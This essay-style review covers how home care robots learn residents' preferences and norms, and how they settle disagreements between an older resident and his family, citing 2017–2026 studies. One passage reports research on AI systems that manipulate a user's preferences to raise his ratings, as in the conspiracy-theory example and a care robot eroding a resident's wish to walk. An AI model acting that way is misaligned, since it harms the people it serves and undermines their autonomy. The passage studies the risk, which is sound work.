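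The rule assumes that the answer will remove the robot's uncertainty and that the robot can't learn just as well by acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its system keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants. For each possible question, it simulates the answers, estimates how much they would improve its plan, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It then does a similar calculation for acting at once, counting anything it would learn if the user corrected it. It asks only when asking scores higher. Under this method, a robot could reasonably guess where a mug goes, but it should ask whom to tell about a fall.

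They tested the system on simulated cooking tasks in which each simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. When given other users' preferences as examples, the system satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the hidden preferences. A model trained specially for the task satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. A system that always asked did about six percentage points worse than the new one, so more questions didn't guarantee better service. Because the simulated users were language models, the tests didn't measure whether people would tire of the questions.

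On a separate question-answering test, reasoning models also tended to ask for less clarification when they had more time to reason. They seemed to use the extra time to improve their answers to questions they might have misunderstood. This is a concern for anyone who plans to let a general-purpose language model decide when to ask.

### Choosing the question and the moment

Once a robot has decided to ask a question, it has to choose which one. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) has the robot ask the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. If it can't tell whether someone is making oatmeal or a parfait, for instance, it asks whether the dish should be warm or chilled. This works well when all of the robot's uncertainty matters to the task, but otherwise the robot may ask about something that makes no difference. *Improving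 through Interaction* (2026) warns that the most informative questions can also put people off. When a robot learns by asking people to rank options, the most informative options are the ones it can't decide between, which may not be very good. The user sees no improvement even as the robot's estimate of their preferences gets more accurate, and may reasonably give up teaching it.

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) addresses what a robot can't learn about a household just by looking. A robot can recognise a cup, for example, but it can't see whose cup it is, what they drink from it or whether anyone else may use it. The user wears smart glasses that share her view with the robot while she goes about her day. The robot picks out an object, usually the one that takes up the most space in view, and looks up household tasks in which it might have to handle that object. A language model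 then identifies which personal facts would change how the robot did those tasks and leaves out any that are already known.

The model gives each remaining gap two scores from 0 to 2, one for relevance to what the user is doing and one for usefulness to the robot later. The system multiplies the scores and asks about the gap with the highest product. If the user is drinking from a cup, the system might ask, "What do you usually drink from this cup?" The user can answer or skip the question. If she says that she only uses the cup for water, the system stores both that she drinks water from it and that she uses it for nothing else.

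The researchers tested this on 18 people, aged 19 to 33, who tidied away three sets of five objects in a laboratory arranged like a home. In one round they decided for themselves what to tell the robot, in another it questioned them afterwards, and in a third it asked as they tidied. On a seven-point scale, people rated the burden of working out what the robot still needed to know at an average of 4.67 when they taught unprompted, 2.87 with questions afterwards and 2.72 with questions during the task. They had to think back over what they had done more when questioned afterwards (5.33) than during the task (3.56). Questions during the task seemed to interrupt them more (3.20 against 2.28), though the statistical evidence for that was weak. Overall workload hardly differed. Eleven people liked questions during the task best, five preferred questions afterwards and two preferred to teach unprompted.

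A robot's questions seem to shift the effort of teaching more than they reduce it. That could still suit an older person whose memory is starting to fail, since she would be holding the cup when she answered. But no older people took part. A question may be unsafe as well as annoying for somebody who has to concentrate on carrying a full cup without falling, so the robot should wait until she has put it down.

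Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the robot learned the right facts. Participants handled objects that the researchers supplied and told them to treat as their own, so many of the "right" facts were partly invented. One participant complained that the robot would say it had remembered something without saying what. If it repeated the stored fact aloud, the user could catch a mistake before the robot acted on it. The scoring also leaves out the harm of a wrong guess and the disruption of interrupting the user. It only ranks possible questions, so a designer would still need something like the asking rule to decide whether the best one was worth asking. The glasses also carry a camera wherever the wearer goes, including the bathroom, so the household's limits on recording have to apply to them too.

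### Learning from a day's activity

Other systems need no teaching. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) built one that learns a routine from video. Its memory divides the routine into phases, such as preparing breakfast and eating it. For each phase, it lists the cues that should prompt the robot to help and the events that lead to the next phase. The right response to a cue can therefore depend on the phase. If there is an empty bowl on the desk, the robot should bring the cereal before breakfast but take the bowl away afterwards. During the day, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, compares the scene with this memory once a second. At night, the model reviews the recording and revises the memory.

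In a five-day test of one morning routine at a desk, the robot had to predict when to bring and put away cereal and milk, clear the bowl and throw away a used wipe. The delay before it predicted the right task fell from about five seconds on the first day to one second on the fifth. When the user switched from eating cereal to taking vitamins, the system recovered after one nightly update. It also became more likely than cautious systems to offer unneeded help.

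That eagerness could do harm in a care setting. The nightly review treats things the user did for herself as missed opportunities to help. Marie's nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen for her water, but a robot that learned from her walks in this way would soon have the glass waiting by her chair, which would end the routine. The memory should therefore mark the tasks a resident wants to keep doing, and the robot should leave those alone unless she asks.

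*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) makes better use of what people do for themselves. It compares the tasks someone does alone with those she asks the robot to do, and uses the difference to interpret vague requests such as "help me with the laundry". A vision-language model rates each task as low, medium or high on 15 demands, including strength, reaching overhead, bending, eyesight and memory. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then learns which demands lead her to ask for help. It uses the same S-shaped curve as the choice model, with a weighted sum of the demands in place of the difference in reward. It learns only from the past seven days, so it can adapt if, for example, her back gets worse.

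When the resident makes a vague request, the vision-language model proposes ten possible tasks and scores each for how well it fits the situation. The system multiplies each score by the estimated probability that she would want help with that kind of task, then offers her the best options. She makes the final choice and can reject a wrong suggestion with little inconvenience.

Aliasghari and Nejat tested three home scenarios ten times each. The user had previously asked for help with tasks that required reaching high in the first scenario, bending down in the second and heavy lifting in the third. Each scenario ended with the same vague request for help with the laundry. At least one of the top two suggestions both fitted the pattern and helped to get the washing started in nine trials of the first scenario and all ten trials of the other two. When the researchers removed the preference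 score, which reflected the user's history, neither of the top two suggestions involved reaching in seven trials of the first scenario, and neither involved lifting in six trials of the third.

The system took 56 to 76 seconds on average to make its suggestions, a long wait for someone with a bad leg standing at a washing machine. With less reasoning, it took 20 to 24 seconds, but the successes fell to eight, ten and seven. The system also missed quick actions between camera frames, such as pressing a button, so it might offer to do something the user had just done. There has been no user study so far, and the researchers designed the patterns to be clear. Real requests follow less clear patterns. For example, Louis might lift a heavy basket himself because his son is watching, and ask for help with a light one because he is tired.

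### Recording norms as well as preferences

The methods so far estimate what one person wants. Reward numbers suit this because a person will give up one preference to satisfy another. Louis may accept the wrong mug to get his tea sooner. Household norms fit reward numbers less well. If knocking on the bedroom door were just another term in the reward, the robot would enter without knocking whenever the reward for delivering the tea before it got cold was large enough.

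*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* sets out what a robot would have to store instead. Its definition of a norm resembles Bicchieri's and ties each norm to a particular context. The paper writes a norm as D(A, C), where A is an action, C is the context and D is a number from 0 (forbidden) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required). Values in between cover weaker demands, such as things people merely frown upon. When two norms conflict, the robot should break the weaker one.

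When the researchers asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the answers were specific to the scene. Norms within a house are likely to depend on context too, so a robot may be welcome in the kitchen at noon but not at midnight.

For a community, the paper would also have the robot estimate how many people follow each norm. In a household of two, names are more useful than a percentage. The robot's records might therefore look like this:

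| | A preference | A household norm |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Tea in the thin china cup | Knock and wait before entering the bedroom |
| Who holds it | The wife | Husband and wife, who both expect it of each other and of the robot |
| Context | Afternoons at home | Whenever the door is closed |
| Strength | Mild: a mug will do if the cup is dirty | Strong: 0.95 on the scale from forbidden to required |
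| Exceptions | None known | A fall alarm from inside the room |
| Evidence | Nine choices out of ten | Both said so in the interview |

Storing norms explicitly also lets the robot explain its actions. A system that has only learned to copy people can report that knocking scored best, but it can't tell a visitor that the couple expect it, or detect when two of its rules conflict.

Norms are harder than preferences to learn by observation. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* lists four kinds of evidence: explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval. A habit that inconveniences one person but benefits another, such as waiting one's turn, suggests a norm. But when people obey a prohibition, there is nothing to observe. A robot could live with a couple for a year, never see the wife open her husband's desk drawer,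 and be unable to tell whether she isn't allowed to or doesn't want to. People seldom praise one another for following a rule, and they usually express disapproval only after somebody has broken one, so a robot that relied on being told off would have to break a rule before learning it. The paper recommends giving the robot a starting set of norms and letting it update them through instruction, observation and requests for advice. In a home, most of that starting set can come from the interview before installation.

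### Who teaches the robot

The reward in the choice model represents the preferences of whoever made the choice. In Shankar and colleagues' study, participants' comments on the robot described what they wanted for themselves. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment planned at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which carers will teach the robot. It has no results yet. The teachers will be doctors, nurses and therapists who work with older adults, along with relatives, friends and neighbours who see an older person at least once a month. None will have a background in robotics or computer science.

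The participants will teach a pair of robot arms by physically guiding them, in a real house the university uses for research. On the first visit, they will learn how to break a task into smaller skills and practise teaching them. On the second, they will teach new tasks with automated feedback, which includes an AI model's comments on their plan, a preview in augmented reality and a chance to watch the real robot try. On the third, they will choose and teach tasks of their own. A comparison group will skip the first visit. The researchers will measure how well the robot does the tasks, how accurately people predict its performance, and how usable, trustworthy and tiring they find the system. They also plan to publish the recordings for other researchers.

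This experiment should show whether carers can teach a robot without an expert in the room, which most earlier laboratory studies couldn't show. Carers are a sensible choice for many tasks, since a physiotherapist knows how to support someone's arm without hurting it, and a resident with a weak grip may be unable to guide a robot at all. But no older person is due to teach the robot or judge what it has learned. The robot could get full marks in the experiment for a task that the person receiving care would rather do herself or have done differently.

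The third visit makes this more important, because carers will then decide what to teach the robot. In the Korean survey, care workers most wanted help with lifting, which involves the touching that worried many of the older people. A robot taught only by carers would probably get good at the tasks carers find hard.

A robot should record who taught it each thing, and keep skills separate from preferences. Carers can teach it how to do a task, but the resident decides whether the robot should do that task for her and how she would like it done. When several people's preferences count, the robot should estimate each person's separately. For example, if one of Louis's daughters-in-law teaches the robot to fold shirts, Louis can still tell it to hang his up.

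## Telling a resident's own wish from habit or family pressure

Suppose Louis goes to bed at nine. After a few months, his robot can predict this well enough to dim the lights and put water by his bed at the right time. Its predictions still may not show whether he wants to go to bed then. His relatives often spend the evening with him, and he may go to bed because it is a polite way to get them to leave.

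Louis's reason for dimming the lights at nine matters on the evenings when he is alone. Dimming them for him is a small kindness if he likes an early night. But if he only wanted his visitors to leave, the robot is interrupting his poker to follow a timetable set by his relatives' visits.

### What a hundred evenings can't show

If the robot starts by giving each explanation a 50 per cent chance, and both predict a nine o'clock bedtime on 95 per cent of visiting evenings, seeing Louis go to bed at nine on those evenings won't help it choose between them. Each time he does, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of both explanations by the same 0.95. After a hundred such evenings, the chance that Louis likes early nights is still 50 per cent.

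The robot needs evenings on which the explanations disagree. Suppose that when Louis is alone, he goes to bed at nine 90 per cent of the time if he likes to, but only 30 per cent of the time if the visitors are the reason. A late night alone then has a 10 per cent chance under the first explanation and a 70 per cent chance under the second. After two late nights alone, the chance that he likes going to bed at nine is:

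(0.1² × 0.5) / (0.1² × 0.5 + 0.7² × 0.5) = 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.02

Two evenings have cut the probability from 50 per cent to 2 per cent. But the robot's makers might never notice the mistake if they judged the robot only on its predictions. With visitors on nine evenings in ten, a robot that always expected nine o'clock would be right 88.5 per cent of the time, even if the visitors were the only reason for that hour.

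Habit is harder to detect. Perhaps Louis had to be up at five for most of his working life and has never thought about his bedtime since. If so, he would also go to bed at nine on 90 per cent of evenings alone. Suppose the robot starts by treating the three explanations as equally likely, then sees him go to bed at nine on two evenings alone. It would now put the probability that he likes going to bed then at 47 per cent, that it is habit at 47 per cent, and that it is because of the visitors at 5 per cent. It has nearly ruled out the visitors but is no closer to telling a wish from a habit. To do that, somebody would have to ask Louis or give him a reason to stay up.

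Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which is what he wants, and a planner, which turns his wants into actions, mistakes and biases included. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't work out what he wants from that alone, because any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. A resident who goes to bed at nine every night may love doing so, or he may hate it and consistently fail to act on what he wants.

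Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Some of the simplest explanations by this measure are absurd, such as that Louis wants nothing and just behaves this way. They also argue that any sensible account of his wishes has an opposite that is about as simple. These results depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined exactly, so part of the argument is only semi-formal.

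People read each other's wishes fairly well because they share assumptions about how wishes lead to behaviour. A robot needs such assumptions too, and it can't get them from behaviour alone. In the bedtime example, the assumption is that Louis is more likely to do what he wants when he is alone. That is usually sensible, but a designer had to choose the figures of 90 and 30 per cent. The assumption could also be wrong for Louis, because he has a weak leg and, on a late night alone, may have been unable to get out of his chair.

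### Seven troubles with following norms

Norms raise the same difficulty, because people often follow norms they don't endorse. Critics of norm-following robots have listed seven problems, mostly using examples from workplaces and whole societies. Some of these problems matter less in a home and others more.

| Trouble | What it could look like at home | In a household of two |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm bias:** designers build in their own group's customs | The robot sets out separate plates for a family that eats from shared dishes. | Survives, but either person can correct it in a sentence. |
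| **Paternalism:** someone else picks the norms for people's own good | The robot ignores any order that contains a swear word. | Survives in full. |
| **Tyranny of the majority:** the robot adopts what most people want | Visiting relatives outnumber the residents, and the robot adopts their rules. | Matters less, as long as the robot doesn't count visitors. |
| **Pluralistic ignorance:** people follow a norm they privately dislike because they think the others support it | A couple eat at six, each believing that the other insists on it. | Survives, though one frank conversation could end it. |
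| **Paths of least resistance:** people keep a norm they mean to drop because keeping it is easier | A couple agree that he should cook now that her hands hurt, but the robot still brings her the pans. | Survives. |
| **Outdated norms:** the robot keeps a norm that people have dropped | The robot turns the radio down at two for a husband's nap, months after his death. | Matters more, because one event can end a norm overnight. |
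| **Norm change caused by the robot:** people adjust their manners or habits to suit it | After months of giving the robot curt orders, a couple speak to each other the same way. | Survives, since the robot may be the only other company they have. |

Even in a household of two, where there is no majority, one person can dominate the data a robot learns from. If a husband is at home all day and gives 270 of the 300 instructions, a robot that pools them will learn his version of the house rules rather than his wife's. The robot can prevent this by keeping a separate estimate of what each person wants.

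Pluralistic ignorance is easy to miss because everyone's behaviour is consistent. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many students disliked heavy drinking but went along with it because they thought their friends approved. Similarly, Louis may go to bed at nine because he thinks his family want to get home, while they stay until nine because they think he wants the company. If the robot then dims the lights at nine, each side will take it as a sign of what the other wants.

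Outdated norms pose a different problem, because when someone breaks a norm, it may be a lapse or the first sign that the norm is ending. In an office of fifty, a robot can wait to see whether other people follow. When a wife stops knocking on her husband's study door and only the two of them live there, the robot has nobody else to watch. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), on AI systems that learn people's moral preferences, suggests reweighting the data when a change is legitimate and using methods that tolerate random variation when it is noise. But the robot would first have to know which it was seeing, so in a household of two it should ask.

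### Wanting less because less is on offer

A wish can be sincere, steady and free of pressure from others, yet still reflect a lack of options. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Martha Nussbaum, quoted in *Applying the Consensual Method of Estimating Poverty*, observes that people usually adjust their desires to what is available, and that they may be slow to want things they have never had because they don't know what those things would be like. *Quality of life in a broader perspective* (van Loon, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of isolated people, who can come to feel that they need no more company.

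A robot would struggle to notice whether a resident has chosen his situation or resigned himself to it. The economist Amartya Sen illustrates the role of choice by comparing fasting with starving. Neither person eats, but the one who is fasting could eat. Frank has one old friend to talk to about fishing and says he is too old to make new ones. He may be content with one good friend, or he may have stopped hoping for more, but his robot would record the same monthly call either way.

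Care researchers have tried to address this with the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), a questionnaire widely used in the UK. It covers eight areas of life, including social contact and control over daily life, and offers four answers for each, the best being that things are as the person wants. According to van Loon and colleagues, this wording encourages people to consider whether their situation could be better. The eight areas also provide an outside standard, and the scoring weights come from the judgements of about 1,000 members of the public.

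These measures only partly solve the problem. A woman who has given up on visitors could honestly choose the best answer, and the public's weights would not correct her score because they apply to whichever answer she picks. A robot can still use the outside standard to judge when it might be worth offering something. If a resident sees nobody for three weeks, the robot has a reason to offer a visit or a call even if she seems content, but it isn't entitled to conclude that she is wrong about her own life.

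Many older people regard adapting as an achievement. *What does quality of life mean to older adults?* brings together research in which they describe accepting and coping with loss as essential to their well-being. One 86-year-old might once have defined a good life by health, income and friends, but now thinks it depends on adjusting as things get harder, without losing gratitude or joy. ASCOT's developers also regard coping as positive. A robot that treated every lowered expectation as a symptom would insult people who had worked hard to accept their circumstances.

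Louis's walking frame is a less sympathetic case because his family took away his sticks. If he says in six months that he has got used to the frame, he will be describing a preference they helped to produce. The obvious test is to give him the sticks back for a while, with a physiotherapist's advice, and see which he chooses.

### When the robot changes what people want

The robot can change a resident's preferences too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the AI's actions alter the reward function it is trying to satisfy. In one simplified example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further one at +100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than leaving him alone.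 A system that maximizes the sum of his in-the-moment ratings will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

A care robot could do something similar without intending to mislead anyone. Marie dislikes being told to walk to the window. A robot trained to maximise her satisfaction over several months could keep suggesting the walk, or it could bring her water and tell her not to worry about her ulcers. If she gradually stopped wanting to walk, bringing water and reassuring her would earn higher ratings, and by then she might sincerely prefer it.

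Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing wishes should count, and found problems with all of them. If the robot serves the wishes Marie had on the day it arrived, it may hold her to them after she has good reason to change her mind. If it serves her wishes at each moment, or her final ones, it has an incentive to change them. It could serve the wishes she would have had without a robot, but it won't help her improve on them and may still influence her badly. A stricter version forbids any influence on her wishes, which often leaves the robot little to do. Planning only one step ahead rules out long campaigns of persuasion but not quick tricks, and it makes the robot less capable. Treating one set of wishes as the correct one requires somebody to choose it.

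The eighth approach lets the robot act only if every version of Marie, past or future, would consider the result at least as good as the robot doing nothing. This protects all of them, but often only doing nothing passes the test. The examples are small and invented, and they assume that the system knows exactly how people's wishes change. A home robot would face a harder problem because it wouldn't know that.

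In a later reply, *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that designers should limit it instead of trying to remove it. Their system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within set limits. One restricts how much conflict it may create between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments, which for Marie might be her comfort in the chair and her wish to go on living at home. Another is that the person should endorse, at the end, how things have gone.

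This is more practical than a rule that usually recommends doing nothing, but it is so far only a mathematical sketch. Nobody has established how much inner conflict is too much. Marie also gives her final endorsement after the robot has been influencing her for months, so her endorsement alone can't show that the influence was acceptable. Kanwal and Tran want separate limits on manipulation partly for this reason. Their formulas don't mention one useful safeguard, the record of Marie's interview before the robot arrived. Later testing can use it to measure how far her wishes have drifted.

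Physical robots may influence people more than software on a screen does, though the evidence is mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites healthcare research in which people trusted a physical robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions more readily, but also studies that found no difference in trust. The review, based on the literature and debates among sixteen experts, identifies five risks of robots that adapt to individuals: loss of autonomy, biased models of the user, dehumanisation, manipulation and loss of privacy.

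A biased model can make a robot's predictions more accurate while its understanding of a resident gets worse. Suppose a robot wrongly decides that a resident can't manage her buttons and starts doing them up for her. She stops trying, and after a few months she really does need help. The robot's prediction is now correct, so the robot becomes more confident in it. Because the system's own measures would show success, Andriella and colleagues want people outside the system to check for bias and to measure whether users keep their skills and confidence.

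They also argue that the main threat to privacy comes from what a robot infers, more than from what it records. People nearby can often work out the inference from the robot's behaviour. If it lights the way to the bathroom four times a night, an overnight guest will learn something the resident may never have told anyone. The argument about dehumanisation is that even an accurate profile can reduce a person to the things it measures. The review acknowledges that this argument is mostly conceptual so far.

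### Remedies and what they cost

The review's safeguards include showing people what the robot has inferred, letting them override it, and having the robot forget old information and try alternatives within limits. Nobody has tested these safeguards together in homes. Along with two simpler measures, asking residents questions in private and noting who is present, they would help with most of the problems above, but each has a drawback.

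**Private questions.** The robot can wait until the visitors have left and ask Louis, "When would you go to bed if nobody came round?" This can distinguish his own wish from habit or family pressure much faster than waiting to observe him on evenings when he is alone. The robot can also ask each partner in a couple privately what time they would really like dinner. But if both would prefer seven o'clock, it can't tell either of them without breaking the other's confidence. It could ask each for permission to raise the subject.

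People may also answer untruthfully in private, as Marie does with her nurse, and the wording of a question can shape the answer. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments in which people judged the same medical treatment differently depending on whether they were told the chance of surviving or of dying. A leading question such as "Wouldn't you rather stay up?" is therefore a poor way to learn what a resident wants.

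**Observation when alone.** To learn from Louis's evenings alone, the robot has to know who is in the house. A log of every visitor would be useful to a suspicious relative, so the robot should store only whether Louis was alone. He must also be confident that nobody else will see what it learns, because he isn't really alone if his family can read his bedtimes. The method reduces his privacy at the time when he has most of it, and it is of little use for a couple who are never apart.

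A learned rule should expire unless somebody renews it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants aim at their current estimate of what a user wants, so they fail to account for changes in the user. In *A Conceptual Model of Engagement Profiles Throughout the Decades of Older Adulthood*, participants aged 75 and over said their desire to take part in particular activities had changed over the previous five years, often towards quiet pastimes at home. One quoted an 82-year-old friend: "one thing a week is all I care to do".

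That finding shows that wishes change but not how quickly, so the review dates are a matter of judgement. Three months might suit a wish about bedtime, and a year might suit one about a cupboard. A bereavement, a stay in hospital or a new carer should bring the review forward. Having to teach the robot again could tire or even upset someone whose memory is failing and who relies on a fixed routine. When a date passes, the robot should ask her whether her wish has changed, perhaps with a carer's help, and carry on as before in the meantime.

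**Offering alternatives.** Renewing a rule isn't enough if the resident has adapted to it. Carroll and colleagues warn that relearning someone's preferences at intervals may not free them from a locked-in preference, since they may just express it again. The robot should therefore sometimes offer something different. On one evening in ten, it might ask Louis whether he would like to keep the lights on and watch a film. If he has forgotten what a late night is like, he may need to try a few before he can say whether he likes them. For Frank, the alternative could be a short trial of the fishing forum.

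Andriella and colleagues recommend introducing novelty gradually and openly, and they warn that unpredictability can distress some people, such as autistic children. The same caution seems wise for people with dementia. The robot shouldn't run secret experiments on anyone. If Louis turns down the film twice, the robot should stop offering it for a good while, because repeated offers would also pressure him.

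Louis should be able to see or hear what the robot has concluded about him, along with the evidence, for example: "You like to go to bed at nine. You did so on 41 evenings, and you had visitors on 38 of them." He can see at once that the visitors might explain his bedtime. This remedy needs no new information about him, so it is a good place to start. But a long list would be tedious, and a confident statement about what he likes might persuade him that it is true. In a couple, each partner needs a private list. Andriella and colleagues leave open how to protect one person's information from others in the same home.

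### Is the probing worse than the mistake?

Someone could fairly object that all this makes the robot a nuisance and a snoop. Louis can easily ignore a robot that dims the lights at nine, but one that asks why he goes to bed, notes whether he is alone and tempts him with films is prying into matters most friends would leave alone. It is also odd to protect him from his relatives' interference by having a machine monitor his private life more closely.

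The objection applies to most of what happens in a home. The robot has no reason to find out which explanation is true if it would act the same way regardless. If it guesses wrong about the lights, Louis has to walk to the switch, which matters a little because of his leg, but hardly enough to justify investigating. Investigating is easier to justify when the robot is about to do something for Louis that he would otherwise do himself, or when it would repeat a wrong guess for months without his complaining.

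A robot can avoid both probing and guessing by declining to learn. Andriella and colleagues' first recommendation is to ask whether a robot needs to adapt to the person at all, and for a bedtime it may well not need to. Louis can tell the robot when to dim the lights, or do it himself. He should also be able to tell it not to ask about his evenings. The robot should then stop trying to work out the answer from what it sees, and leave the lights alone.

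## Choosing an action when resident and family disagree

Louis's permission table specifies who may change the fall alert, but no table can list every disagreement in a home. His son may want the hall light on all night when Louis wants it off. A daughter-in-law may message the robot from work to ask whether Louis has been on the floor today. Even if the robot estimates each person's wishes separately, it needs a rule for turning those estimates into one action. The rules range from adding up scores to letting an AI model decide. Some give Louis very little control over what happens after he falls, and an installer could easily miss this.

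### Adding up, voting and ranking

Take the fall alert before Louis had agreed to anything. Suppose the robot has three options and has scored how much each person likes them, from 0 to 10:

| | Alert at once | Alert after 15 minutes | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louis | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| First daughter-in-law | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Second daughter-in-law | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 22 | 10 |

Adding up the scores selects the fifteen-minute delay. A majority vote selects the immediate alert, by two to one. Strict priority, in which the robot serves the highest-ranked person first, selects sending no alert if that person is Louis. A rule that protects whoever does worst selects the delay, because nobody scores it below 6. A veto only removes options, so if Louis rules out the immediate alert, the robot needs another rule to choose between the remaining two.

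Adding up the scores works well here because it finds the compromise, but it assumes that Louis's 10 means as much as his daughter-in-law's 10. Preference learning estimates each person's rewards on that person's own scale, so it can't show how to convert one scale into another. Somebody has to choose the conversion, usually by giving each person a weight. With these scores, Louis's weight would have to be more than 4 for the robot to send no alert, and more than 6 if there were a third relative with the same scores as the other two.

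Adding up people's values also rewards exaggeration. If one daughter-in-law says that the delayed alert is worth only 5 to her, its total falls to 19 and the immediate alert wins with 20. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study this problem with mathematical models of a robot that learns what several people want from what they do, then tries to serve them all. They apply Gibbard's theorem, from voting theory. If people care much more about what the robot does later than about what they do while teaching it, a rule that doesn't use chance can remove every incentive to mislead the robot only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person choose.

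Both exceptions matter in a home. If the only options are alert and no alert, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie, but the relatives can still outvote Louis on alerts about his own falls. Letting Louis choose also gives nobody a reason to mislead the robot, but his relatives would still have a reason to pressure him, and the robot might never see it.

In a second paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people have less reason to mislead a robot when their demonstrations have real consequences for them. In a simplified vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation fell from a third to a ninth when the voters also felt the direct effects of their own choices. By this reasoning, a daughter-in-law who drives over at two in the morning gives better evidence of her concern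 than one who gives the immediate alert a 10. But effort is also an imperfect measure, because the drive is easier for someone who lives nearby, and a frail man can't drive anywhere to show how much he values his privacy.

A robot may settle disagreements by a voting rule that its designers never planned. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when the standard learning method pools choices from people who want different things, it implicitly ranks the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the probability that a random person in the pool would prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. If Louis and his two daughters-in-law each supplied a third of the choices, and always chose according to the table, the immediate alert would score 0.67, the delayed alert 0.50 and no alert 0.33. The robot would then report every fall immediately, siding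 with the majority even though nobody had decided that it should.

### Weighing reasons

A robot can also compare people's reasons. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (November 2025) proposed a method for a robot that tests older people for frailty. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the care recipient may disagree about whether to repeat it. The robot treats each person's reasons, its own observations and the two options as "arguments" in a diagram. An argument can strengthen another by supporting it or weaken it by attacking it. Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and the two options start with equal scores.

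The robot then calculates each argument's final strength with a formula called the Quadratic Energy model. It first adds up the strengths of the argument's supporters and subtracts the strengths of its attackers:

E = supporters − attackers

If E is greater than zero, the argument gets stronger:

strength = base + (1 − base) × E² / (1 + E²)

If E is zero or less, the argument stays the same or gets weaker:

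strength = base − base × E² / (1 + E²)

The fraction E² / (1 + E²) is between 0 and 1 and determines how far the argument's score moves from its base score towards 1 or 0. An argument with no supporters or attackers keeps its base score.

In the first example, the caregiver wants to repeat any test that goes wrong and gives two reasons, one of which is that she believes in second chances. The care recipient is short of time and does not want to repeat anything. Every base score is 0.5. The caregiver's reasons support "repeat" and attack "don't repeat", and the care recipient's reason does the opposite. For "repeat", E is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the fraction is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2:

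repeat = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

don't repeat = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

So the robot plans to repeat. Then the care recipient loses his balance while standing with his feet together. This observation supports a new argument, that he may be at risk of falling, and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. This argument attacks "repeat", so E becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The strengths are now 0.495 for "repeat" and 0.505 for "don't repeat", so the robot decides not to repeat.

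With this method, anyone can trace the result to the reasons behind it, and the robot can take account of a new observation without retraining. But the decision in the example depends on a difference of 0.01 between scores that nobody measured precisely. Only an exact tie counts as unresolved, in which case the robot can ask the users for more input or fall back on another rule, such as choosing the most efficient option. Treating near-ties the same way would be more sensible.

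### How the settings affect the result

Civit and colleagues also tested every combination of arguments, with all base scores at 0.5. In one scenario, the care recipient wanted to repeat a test and the caregiver did not. Seven arguments could each be on or off, making 128 combinations. "Repeat" won in 1.6 per cent of them, "don't repeat" won in 92.2 per cent, and the rest were ties. These percentages are shares of program configurations, so they don't measure how often a real care recipient would get her way.

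The 1.6 per cent figure is mostly due to which arguments were chosen. Four of the seven are warning signs, such as losing one's balance, and any one of them activates the fall risk. The fall risk is present in 120 of the 128 combinations, and "repeat" never wins in those. Of the other eight, each option wins two and four are ties. In the reverse scenario, where the care recipient did not want to repeat the test, "don't repeat" won 83.2 per cent of 262,144 combinations. The program favours caution more than it favours either person. In the clinic, that helps a care recipient who wants to stop, but in Louis's home it would help the relatives who want an alert.

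Raising the base score of the fall risk made the robot even more cautious. Designers might also raise the scores of caregivers' health-related arguments, since caregivers may know more about health. Civit and colleagues say this could improve decisions, but warn that it risks a systematic bias towards caregivers at the expense of the care recipient's autonomy. The bias would be hard to notice because each higher score could look reasonable by itself.

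The method needs more testing. The arguments came from sessions with healthcare professionals and care recipients and from observing assessments, but the published results are worked examples and calculations. Nobody has yet shown that people who use the method accept its decisions. The robot also can't yet extract arguments from conversation or explain its choice to users.

### Why a strong reason isn't a veto

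The same formula can apply to Louis's fall alert. His daughters-in-law give two reasons for an immediate alert: he could be badly hurt, and they have to nurse him for days after a long fall. He gives one reason against it, that he doesn't want people rushing round. With every score at 0.5, the calculation is the same as in the clinic example, so "alert" gets 0.6 and "don't alert" gets 0.4.

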